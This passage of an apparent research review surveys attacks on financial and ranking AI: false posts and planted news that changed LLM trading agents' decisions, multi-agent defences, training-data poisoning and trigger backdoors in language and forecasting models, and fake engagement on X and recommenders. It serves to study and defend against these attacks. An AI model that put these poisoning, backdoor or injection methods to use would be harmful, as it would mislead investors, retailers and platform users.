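The averages combine very different results for different models and attacks. Reports of false events succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o but 43% against GPT-5. An invented indicator panel never changed GPT-4o's decisions but changed 60% of GPT-5's. The false event reports did not change GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks it did not already favour. Some of GPT-5's changes may also be random, because users can't reduce the variation in its answers. The 150 runs without planted text covered only GPT-4o-mini,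 so they don't show how often GPT-5's decisions vary without an attack. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and none of the attack studies discussed here tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, found bigger differences between models. He asked 12 leading models to predict the direction of something unpredictable. They committed to an answer 37.6% of the time when shown a panel of real market data, 36.8% when shown a panel of invented numbers, and 24.5% when shown neither. But four models never committed, whatever the panel contained, and three committed regardless. The choice of model may therefore matter more than Wang and Saxena's averages suggest, although Aggarwal tested forecasts rather than trades.

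### When much of the feed is false

An attacker with many accounts can plant many false reports. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of false posts among the posts an agent read from 15% to 75%. In their basic design, three analysts cover social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator combines their reports into a forecast. Only the social media analyst saw the false posts. If it read 20 posts a day and 30% were false, it would see six false posts a day.

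They measured the effect on the agents' opinions before any trade took place:

belief shift = average of (forecast with the attack − forecast without it)

A negative value means the attack made forecasts more pessimistic. The measure suits a campaign that always pushes in one direction. If false posts raised the forecast one day and lowered it by the same amount the next, the average would be zero even though both forecasts were wrong.

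The table shows the results for an attacker who posted only bad news about Apple, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o-mini.

| Share of posts that were false | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, social media analyst | -0.78 | -1.08 | -1.20 | -1.29 | -1.41 |
| Belief shift, coordinator | -0.41 | -0.54 | -0.54 | -0.64 | -0.59 |
| Change in the month's return, percentage points | -0.6 | -3.2 | -3.6 | -4.3 | -4.4 |
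| Change in annualised Sharpe ratio | +0.9 | -5.5 | -6.0 | -6.2 | -6.1 |

Most of the harm had occurred by the time 30% of the posts were false. The coordinator's forecast moved about half as far as the analyst's, because the other two analysts still had genuine information. A second attacker, who posted good and bad news at random, did no clear damage.

All of these results come from one stock in one month, Apple in November 2021. Its shares rose that month, so false bad news was costly because it kept the agent from holding them. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that a negative campaign could have quite different effects in a long falling market.

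The changes in the Sharpe ratio are especially unreliable because the test covered only about 22 trading days. Annualising multiplies the daily ratio by √252, since a year has about 252 trading days. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of the annualised ratio is at least √(252/22), or about 3.4. Comparing the attacked and normal runs on the same days removes some of this noise, but evidently not all, since in one of the other designs an attack that lowered the return by 0.1 percentage points raised the Sharpe ratio by 5.5. The change in return is easier to interpret, although it comes from the same 22 days.

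Sua and colleagues repeated the tests with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the basic design did 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points worse under the same negative campaign. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to GPT-4o-mini, but the repeat tests used the same stock and month.

### Changed trades and lost money

A false report can change a trade without costing the victim money. Wang and Saxena ran their agent for two months on each of six stocks, with $10,000 in cash and $10,000 it could borrow. Planting false good news every day left the agent $1,309 better off on average because prices happened to rise, with most of the gain coming from one stock. Daily false reports of an arrest cost it $309 on average.

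Na and colleagues calculated how changing a single day's decision affected a $100,000 account. False news produced an average gain of $4 per attempt. Many changes made no financial difference, for instance because the simulated account could not sell shares it didn't own. A sustained campaign of false good news did more harm, reducing the average return by between 3.2 and 12.0 percentage points, depending on how the agents worked together.

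*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that learns from the trading agent's reactions. The software makes small changes to real news about bitcoin, such as a different number or cause, and favours the kinds of change that worked before. Over 60 days in 2023, 69% of the items the agent retrieved were false, and 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%) changed. Giving the agent a summary of recent price history reduced the number of changed decisions to 11. The attack lowered the agent's total return only from 23.5% to 22.3%, while three simpler attacks raised it to between 40% and 53%.

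This attacker also needs more access than an ordinary account provides. The software monitors the agent's decisions and changes its instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Without the altered instructions, 14 of the 60 decisions still changed, so most of the effect came from other parts of the attack.

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, compared an agent that chose its own steps with one that followed a fixed sequence. Over October 2025, the first returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with false news. The second returned 5.83% with false news, which they describe as close to its normal result, but its normal return in their other tests was about 1%. If those runs are comparable, the false news increased its return.

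A month of trading is too short to tell such differences from luck. Several of the other attacks in the study require access to the agent's own system. The worst made the fixed-sequence agent misread its own holdings, and the agent lost 61% of its money.

### Several agents instead of one

Many developers divide the work among several agents, partly in the hope that the agents will catch one another's mistakes. Wang and Saxena compared four designs on eight stocks. A single agent changed its decision in 75% of attacks. The rate was 28% for a chain from news analyst to risk evaluator to trader. It was lowest, at 9%, when three analysts reported to a central aggregator, which wrote a summary for the trader. Debate hardly helped, as 74% of attacks still succeeded when three analysts discussed the news for two rounds before a trader acted on the full record.

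The false story appeared in the agents' messages in every run of every design. With a central aggregator, the trader received a hedged summary and usually did nothing. In the debate design, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus.

The 9% may partly reflect a tendency not to trade. Without an attack, the design with an aggregator traded on only one of the eight stocks, but the single agent did too. A trader that ignores a false report of an arrest might also ignore a real one, and Wang and Saxena did not test the design on real news of that kind.

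Sua and colleagues also found that coordinators helped. Their single agent lost 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points of return under the negative campaign, whatever share of the posts was false. A design with two coordinators that consulted each other lost at most 2.4 points. When one coordinator looked only for reasons to buy and the other only for reasons to sell, the loss was at most 1.3 points. Three coordinators with overlapping tasks did about as well. But with Qwen2.5-7B, the basic design, which has one coordinator, lost more than the single agent when 60% or 75% of the posts were false.

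Na and colleagues are less optimistic and conclude that no design is safe in itself. They tested four designs on bitcoin and four large technology stocks over the first three months of 2026. The table shows how often false news reaching one of three analysts led to the trade the attacker wanted.

| Design | GPT-4.1: sell | GPT-4.1: buy | Qwen3: sell | Qwen3: buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
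| Analysts revise their reports after reading the others' | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One central agent decides | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Majority voting with GPT-4.1 was the best protection against a false reason to sell and the worst against a false reason to buy. The team needed two of its three analysts to agree, and on 44.6% of the days when it would not otherwise have bought, at least one of the honest analysts already wanted to buy, so a single deceived analyst completed the majority. When false news or instructions reached two of the three, the attack's success rate rose to 68.7%. The Qwen3 figures for buying are less reliable because that model bought on most days anyway, which left few decisions to change.

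The three studies use similar names for different designs, which may explain why they seem to disagree about central coordination. Na and colleagues' central agent reads the reports and makes the trade itself. Wang and Saxena's aggregator writes a summary for a separate trader with a strict trend-following rule, which adds a step where the trade can fail to happen. A vote also differs from a debate, because the voters never see one another's arguments. Letting analysts revise their reports is closer to a debate. This protected well with GPT-4.1 but was the worst design in both directions with Qwen3.

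The studies also measured success differently. An agent that planned to buy but then did nothing would count as a success for the attacker in Wang and Saxena's test, but not in Na and colleagues' test of false reasons to sell, which counts only sales. Wang and Saxena's analysts also all read the same feed containing the false text, while most analysts in the other two studies had clean information.

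The results are reasonably consistent with the idea that protection depends on whether some agent has independent information and can stop the trade. Under a majority vote, honest analysts can stop it only while they agree, and they can lose that power if they are persuaded in a debate. Adding agents may still help on average, since every multi-agent design that Na and colleagues tested did better than a single agent across attacks that gave false reasons to buy.

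### Would many agents trade together?

Wang and Saxena warn that one false post could make thousands of similar agents trade in the same direction at once. They estimate that an agent with $20,000 to spend trades about $16,000 when it acts on a false report, so 10,000 such agents would trade about $160 million. That is little compared with a normal day's trading in Apple, but it could overwhelm the market for shares in a small company like Halden.

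The study did not measure whether agents would act together. The same reports worked on four models, but success rates alone don't show how often two models make the same mistake. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 60% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 46%, so both could have changed in anywhere from 6% to 46% of the trials. The results also suggest that agents in a crowd would react differently. An invented indicator panel nearly always moves an agent with no plans but rarely moves one that is about to buy, and conservative agents react less than aggressive ones.

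*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) measured how similarly seven models behaved in 64 market scenarios, not in live markets. It compared the part of their trading that did not correct mispricing. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

Similarity matters because it limits the benefit of having many agents. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of N agents is then:

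σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If errors are independent, ρ is zero and the average error approaches zero as agents are added. Otherwise the variance never falls below ρσ². Wang and Saxena's earlier review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. This formula then gives a correlation of about 0.68. The review also uses measured decisions in a simulated market to find how many agents would cause a crash. That number depends on how realistic the simulated market is.

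Agents may also agree because they read the same opinions. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that many models matched the analyst's rating more than 90% of the time when the report they read included it. A false post that imitated an analyst's rating might sway agents in the same way, though the study did not test forged ratings.

Other evidence suggests that language-model agents do not always act alike. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that agents facing identical market conditions often made different trades. These agents differed in the data they used and in how many steps they took before deciding, as the agents of real investors would. Ren and colleagues mention Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did. These findings ease the concern about copying, but agents that never copy one another can still make the same mistake if they all read the same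 false post.

The argument is also weak on timing. Wang and Saxena's agent made one decision per trading day, so their data can't show whether agents would trade within the same few seconds or over several hours. Orders that arrive together move a price much more than the same orders spread across a day. Ren and colleagues found no study of crowd behaviour among agents in live trading. Brokers that let customers connect agents could investigate this, because they have the time and direction of every order.

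## Poisoned posts in training data

The effects of training poisoning remain after the false posts are deleted. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to fit its training data, and deleting a post later does not change them. A sentiment model that learned from planted praise for Halden would therefore keep scoring the company too high even after the toy forums removed every fake post.

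Platforms often remove such posts too slowly to keep them out of training data. Half of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's tests lasted more than five weeks, so a firm that retrained its model every week would probably have trained on many of their posts.

### The attacker's problem and the victim's

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, describe training poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

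attacker: choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*)

victim: θ* = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

Here D is the genuine training data, D_p the planted data and θ the model's parameters. The victim minimises an error L to fit the model to everything it has collected. The attacker wants to raise W, which measures how the finished model behaves on some other data, D′. To judge a set of planted examples, the attacker must therefore work out which model the victim would end up with. In the experiments, the attacker's software changed one planted example at a time and refitted the model, searching for changes that raised W.

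An attacker without the victim's data can collect similar data and test the attack on it. This is easier with public posts than with medical or loan records, because anyone can scrape the same forums the victim uses.

Poisoned training data can cause large errors even in a simple model. In a test on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, it changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients, by 93% on average.

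### How one week can change a sales forecast

Suppose a retailer fits a straight line to seven weeks of data on Robin, Halden's toy.

| Mentions in the week | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys sold | 940 | 960 | 970 | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,030 | 1,060 |

The best-fitting line is sales = 900 + 0.2 × mentions, so 100 more mentions go with 20 more sales. In the eighth week there are 500 genuine mentions and sales of 1,000, both exactly average, but somebody adds 2,000 fake mentions. Refitting the line with that week's data lowers the slope from 0.2 to 0.015. Predicted sales at 1,500 mentions fall from 1,200 to 1,011.

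The slope of a fitted line is Sxy/Sxx. Sxx is the sum of squared distances of the mentions from their mean, and Sxy is the sum of each week's distance in mentions times its distance in sales. Adding one week to n others gives:

new slope = (Sxy + c·Δx·Δy) / (Sxx + c·Δx²), where c = n/(n + 1)

Δx and Δy are the new week's distances from the old means. Because Δx is squared in the denominator, a week with far more mentions than usual can outweigh all the others. In this example, the fake week adds 3,500,000 to an Sxx of 280,000. Even with 100 genuine weeks of the same kind, the fake week would halve the slope.

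The attacker made the model give mentions almost no weight by choosing an ordinary week for the fakes, without falsifying any sales. The same 2,000 mentions in the week before Christmas, when the shop sells 1,800 toys anyway, would raise the slope to 0.385. Without the fakes, that week would have left the slope at 0.2.

A retailer who looks for weeks that fit the line badly may miss the fake one, because that extreme point has pulled the line towards it. The new line is off by only 26 toys for the fake week, and by more than that for five of the seven genuine weeks. Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, repeatedly refits the model without the points that have the largest errors, and in their tests it kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. In this example, the retailer could more simply notice that 2,500 mentions is three times the previous record. Using the logarithm of mentions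 would also help, since the slope would then fall by 64% instead of 93%.

### Three things an attacker might want

The type of attack depends on W. If W is the model's error on all new data, the attacker wants to make the model less accurate overall. A competitor might gain from this, but the victim is likely to notice that its forecasts have become worse.

The experiment closest to a trading system belongs to this group. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes how in 2022 Gallagher and colleagues poisoned models trained on share prices and futures returns. They backtested each training example, swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable tenth, and retrained the model. The model's losses grew by more than 130%. But someone who can only post on social media cannot swap those labels.

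An attacker may instead want one wrong prediction, such as a high score for Halden, while every other company's score stays the same. This would barely change the results of general accuracy tests.

The third kind is a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger such as a rare phrase. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so its owner could test it for months without finding anything. The attacker has to reach the system twice, first through its training data and later by placing the trigger in its input. This lets them choose when the model responds, and the post containing the trigger need not be false or persuasive.

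### Getting into web-scale data

Early research mostly assumed that the attacker could already place examples in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was realistic for huge datasets gathered from the web. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, and some of the domains had expired. Anyone who bought one of these domains could choose what later users of the list would download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the about 400 million images in LAION-400M.

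An even smaller share was enough to make a model err in a test. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection) on their own computers and trained a model on the result. It misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of trials. They searched two collections for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

Their other case, Wikipedia vandalism, is closer to a deleted post. Editors often undo it within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a copy keeps whatever was on the page when it was made. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the copying schedule and the speed of corrections that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that bans and editing limits would probably have kept a real attacker well below that figure.

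A trading firm's archive of posts could have the same weakness. If the firm keeps posts that the platform has deleted, its next model will learn from them. Wikipedia could wait before releasing a copy and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### What 250 documents can plant

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be safer because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

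Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then random nonsense. Training on 100 of these documents did not work, but with 250, models of every size tested learned to produce nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The researchers also trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. In another test, they fine-tuned chat models (gave them a shorter round of extra training) to comply with harmful requests followed by the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

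A share promoter would have little use for nonsense. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that is closer to sentiment scoring. In 2023, Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples during fine-tuning to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A company's name could be such a phrase, though the experiment did not connect the model to any trades.

The results do not show that 250 posts could change a model's output about Apple. Millions of genuine sentences about Apple would contradict the planted ones, whereas a made-up trigger has no other meaning for the model to unlearn. Fewer genuine sentences would contradict false posts about an obscure company such as Halden. The poisoned documents were also much longer than most posts, at about 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor,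 and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of the backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In Souly and colleagues' main tests, extra clean data made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data created a backdoor. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on both those lists and 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

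They found the same pattern with three other kinds of poisoned data.

| What the model learned | Trigger | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers | An instruction to care only about passing a grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
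| Reading other handwritten digits as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third effect is much weaker than the others, since the model gave such answers 4.3% of the time before any training.

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a regression. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), so the model could link German to either. It tends to choose the task, which makes up most of the example. Nobody asks for number lists in ordinary conversation, so the German never appears. Clean lists rule out the task and leave only the name. In their formula, the share of the behaviour that the model shows when it meets the trigger is:

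L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind.

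A vendor that tested a suspicious batch of posts by training a model on that batch alone might therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless. An archive could also supply the contrast without the attacker's help. If planted posts about toy companies all contained one odd hashtag, the archive would still have thousands of genuine posts about toy companies without it.

This does not mean that clean data is generally dangerous. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. They also cite an experiment in which taking a quarter of the data from a clean source almost eliminated a planted preference. Their own results come from two small language models and a digit classifier, trained on data they built for the purpose. The formula doesn't explain why very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes worked alone.

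### Poisoned forecasting models

Forecasting models, which learn from numbers recorded over time, can also have backdoors. *BACKTIME* (2024) set the pattern for later attacks. The attacker picks some of the series in the training data, such as readings from particular traffic sensors, and some moments in time. At each moment, they overwrite a few values in those series with a trigger and replace the values that follow with the ones they want the model to predict. When the trigger later appears in recent data, the model forecasts those values.

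Forecasters train on overlapping windows, so a small edit affects many training examples. According to Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, an edit of k steps appears in L + H + k − 1 windows, where L is the length of the history and H is the length of the forecast. If both are 12 steps long, changing four values affects 27 training examples.

Obioma and colleagues tested four attacks on traffic, weather and electricity data. They counted an attack as successful when the forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to what really happened. In the worst case, the trigger raised the success rate by 99.8 percentage points.

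Attackers can also control the timing and purpose of the false forecast. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the planted pattern appear some time after the trigger, at different times in different series. They mention a false rise in share prices several days ahead, but only as an illustration. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes an attack that chooses false forecasts by how much they harm decisions in an electricity network, rather than by the size of the error. The effect on decisions would matter in a shop too, since a wrong forecast is useless to an attacker if the retailer still orders the same number of toys.

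In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 standard defences to forecasting, and they did poorly. Some examine whole time windows, where a few poisoned series are hard to detect among many clean ones. Others look for examples that are unusually easy or hard for the model to learn, but within a few rounds of training the model fitted the poisoned windows as well as the rest. Retraining on trusted data helped somewhat, if the defender had any.

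Obioma and colleagues' defence looks at the false futures instead of the triggers. If a model is to learn a response, the planted futures must differ from the natural ones in some consistent way:

forecast with trigger − natural forecast = average planted change

A model that minimises squared error learns nothing from an attacker's changes to individual examples if those changes average out to zero for a given history. The defence searches for shapes that recur more often than the daily cycle would explain, then replaces the suspect series' training targets with estimates from the other series. With the defence in place, the trigger raised the success rate by at most 9.6 points. The method suits traffic sensors because neighbouring sensors predict their readings well, but mentions of an obscure toy might have no related series that predict them.

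None of these experiments used social media posts or tried to control a trading system, and all of them let the attacker rewrite the recorded outcomes. An attacker with fake accounts can put a trigger into the record of mentions but can't rewrite the sales or prices that follow. The attacker would have to post before changes they could predict, such as higher sales at Christmas, or cause the changes by trading. A model that forecasts mentions or engagement is easier to poison, because fake accounts can supply both the trigger and the outcome.

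Someone who broke into the retailer's own computers would not have this difficulty. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) simulates an attacker falsifying a supermarket's sales records for three weeks. One version made the forecasting model adjust to low demand without setting off its alarm, but another set it off.

### What frequent retraining changes

Trading firms and retailers retrain their models because markets and tastes change. Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. An attacker who can see the model's decisions can also check whether the last batch of posts worked and adjust the next. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) includes this possibility in its analysis.

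Small amounts of poisoned data can add up over repeated updates. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which an attacker added a few bad examples before each update. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The data was artificial and had only two dimensions, so these figures are weak evidence of how a real model would behave. However, a firm that compared each version only with the previous one could have missed the early drift.

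The proportion of poisoned data also depends on the size of each training batch. Sixty fake posts added to a day's 200 genuine ones make up 23% of that day's data but only 0.08% of a year's. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. That assumption may fail for a daily update even if it holds for the full archive.

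Retraining also lets a defender remove poisoned data. If the retailer fits a new line each week to the last seven weeks, the fake week drops out after seven updates. With a 100-week window, it would stay for almost two years. But the fake week cuts the slope by 93% in the short window and by half in the long one, so a shorter window also makes the model easier to distort. Retraining removes the poison this way only if the firm builds each model from scratch. If it keeps adjusting the old one, the effect may fade slowly, as the German backdoor did, and nobody can predict when it will be gone.

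Retraining a model from scratch doesn't solve the problem if the fake posts are still in the training data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining restores a backdoor when the defender has found only some of the poisoned data. In *MUBox* (2025), methods that try to remove the influence of known bad examples without retraining worked better against some types of attack than others.

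A firm could instead train only on posts that are at least a month old, which gives platforms time to remove fakes. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes measuring attacks by how early they begin and how long they last, because an attacker can buy more posts cheaply but can't backdate them. The delay would have little effect on a model of habits that change slowly, but a trading model would miss the latest month of market behaviour. It would also be hard to apply to recommender systems, where fake users can supply training data every day and the platform needs to learn new users' tastes quickly. Old data may not be clean either, since the model's earlier decisions may have influenced the sales or clicks it learns from.

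## Fake engagement and content ranking

A platform's ranking system learns from its users, so an attacker can use fake accounts to gain an audience by influencing both the system's training data and its estimate of how well a new post is doing.

### How X scores a post

Twitter published the first engagement formula from a major platform in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* On 13 August 2026, X released far more of its code, including the weights it was using. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could run parts of the ranking system.

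When someone opens the default feed, X gathers a few thousand posts from accounts the person follows and from strangers. A model called Phoenix then predicts dozens of the person's possible reactions to each post. X describes each post's score as a weighted combination of these predictions, like the score for the shopper's post about Robin.

Antipov (2026) lists the August weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The newer weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread written after 24 November by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with an AI model's help.

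| Predicted action | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying to an account when both follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Any other reply | 5 | not listed |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 | not listed |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Blocking the author | -31.2 | -31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | -43.2 | -55.72 |
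| Muting the author | -58.8 | -58.8 |
| Reporting | -234 | -234 |

X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and the end of this period, but it raised the weight of a like faster. As a result, the penalty fell from 86.4 times the weight of a like in August to 78.7 times now.

The weights multiply the predicted chance that a viewer will take each action. Social Media Today wrongly presented them as points per action, and many people divided the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The day after the release, X added a comment to the code explaining how the weights work and noting that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts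 0.012.

### What bought replies can do

Suppose two posts about Robin, the invented toy, compete for a place in one parent's feed. One is an honest review that most readers enjoy, and the other is a planted warning that shops are about to run out. The probabilities below are made up, and the weights are X's latest, with the August figure for replies.

| Predicted action | Weight | Review | Warning | Warning after fake replies |
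|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| "Not interested" | -55.72 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.060** | **0.018** | **0.068** |

The review is two and a half times as likely as the warning to get a like, but the warning ranks higher once its predicted reply rate rises by one percentage point. A rise of 0.85 points would be enough to bring the two level, as would a rise of 0.21 points in the predicted rate of copied links.

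However, if the warning annoyed people and the chance of "not interested" rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, its score would fall by 0.056, which is more than the fake replies added. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 when the user doesn't follow its author, so if the parent follows the reviewer but not the warning's author, the chance of a reply has to reach 1.75% instead of 1.35%.

The attacker's harder problem is changing the prediction at all. This formula doesn't count the replies a post already has, so sixty bought replies add nothing by themselves. They might work indirectly if Phoenix learns from them that a certain kind of user replies to a certain kind of post. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If positive reactions work the same way, fake accounts that don't behave like real users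 would have little influence on parents' feeds. Convincing accounts would need a history of toy videos and school gossip, which costs more than an account straight from a vendor. Fake replies could also start an argument that real users join, and those users' reactions would be genuine data.

Likes are easier to exploit, because X uses early ones to choose which new posts to show to strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's account of the code, reports that in August X could lift one little-seen post from a small account to around the 15th or 16th place in a feed. An optional mode, then switched off, would have picked the post by its predicted rate of likes. Mick reports that early likes now help to choose the post, that accounts with up to 50,000 followers qualify, and that the trial lasts for a post's first two hours or 200 views. With so few views, a handful of fake likes can distort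 the rate. If three of 100 viewers like a post, its rate is 3%, and ten fake viewers who all like it would raise that to nearly 12%.

Mick also found that a post can reach strangers in one more way after its first like, and in another after its 32nd. At the prices NATO's researchers found, 32 ready-made accounts on X would cost about 42 cents. X may ignore likes from accounts it suspects of spamming, in which case the attacker would have to pay for better accounts.

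X has begun to treat some engagement as suspect when it ranks posts. In November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's score, which would lower the score of the warning about Robin from 0.068 to below zero. Mick thinks the rule is probably active but could not confirm it, because the last switch is missing from the public code. Another rule, built but switched off, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than seven reposts per hundred likes. An attacker could avoid this penalty by buying more likes, and the rule might penalise accurate reports of grim news, which people often share without liking.

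By publishing its code and artificial data, X helps people who want to manipulate the system, a risk the Knight Institute raised about the 2023 release. An attacker can now study how the parts fit together and train a small copy on the artificial data. The copy would still lack data on how X's real users behave, which the predictions depend on. Attackers also can't confirm that the published code is exactly what X runs, because no one outside the company can check.

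### Fake viewers and the items they connect

Many recommenders use a simpler record of who watched, bought or rated what. If the same people tend to watch two videos, the system suggests either one to viewers of the other. A common measure of the link between items A and B is:

similarity = viewers of both / √(viewers of A × viewers of B)

Suppose a popular children's video has 10,000 viewers and an advertisement praising Robin has 100, with two people having watched both. Their similarity is 2/√(10,000 × 100), or 0.002. A song from the same children's series has 5,000 viewers, 1,000 of whom also watched the popular video, so its similarity to that video is 0.141. Then 300 fake users, equal to 3% of the popular video's audience, watch both the popular video and the advertisement. The advertisement's similarity rises to 302/√(10,300 × 400), or 0.149, while the song's falls to 0.139, which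 puts the advertisement ahead of the song.

The attack is easier because hardly anyone had watched the advertisement. If it had started with 5,000 real viewers, the same 300 fake viewers would have raised its similarity to only 0.04. Popular items are harder to promote this way because real viewers with other tastes outnumber the fake ones.

Researchers have studied such attacks for more than twenty years. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, an early study published by Shyong Lam and John Riedl in 2004, added fake raters to a collection of film ratings. Each fake rater gave the target film a top mark and rated other films either at random or close to each film's average. Rating close to the average made the fakes look more like ordinary viewers and worked better. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote, for much the same reason as the obscure advertisement.

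Later, in 2017, Guolei Yang, Neil Gong and Ying Cai tested fake joint viewing on live services, including YouTube, Amazon and eBay, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. They examined how an attacker with a limited number of fake visits should choose which popular items to pair with the target. The most popular item is not always the best choice, because its existing links are the hardest to overtake.

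In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), Minghong Fang and colleagues calculated which ratings fake users should give to promote a target item. The systems they attacked treat users and items as a network and recommend items closely connected to those a user already likes. When 1% of users were fake, the target item reached up to 580 times as many real users. Such a large multiple is possible only if the item had almost no audience at first. For example, an item previously seen by one user in 10,000 would reach about 6% of users, which would still be a large gain for an unknown seller. The experiments used stored ratings, so no platform was removing suspicious accounts during the attack.

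### Trends made from deleted posts

Some of the best field evidence comes from Twitter's list of trending topics, which shows words and hashtags that many people have suddenly begun to use. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) found more than 19,000 fake trends, promoted by over 108,000 accounts. (Astroturfing means faking grass-roots support.) The fake trends made up at least 20% of the top ten trends worldwide.

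A follow-up study, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), describes how the attackers used a group of accounts to post a chosen keyword in bulk, usually within a minute, and then deleted the posts before the keyword reached Twitter's trends list. The keyword still appeared on the list, so Twitter's software must have either kept counting deleted posts or counted them before they were deleted and never updated the count.

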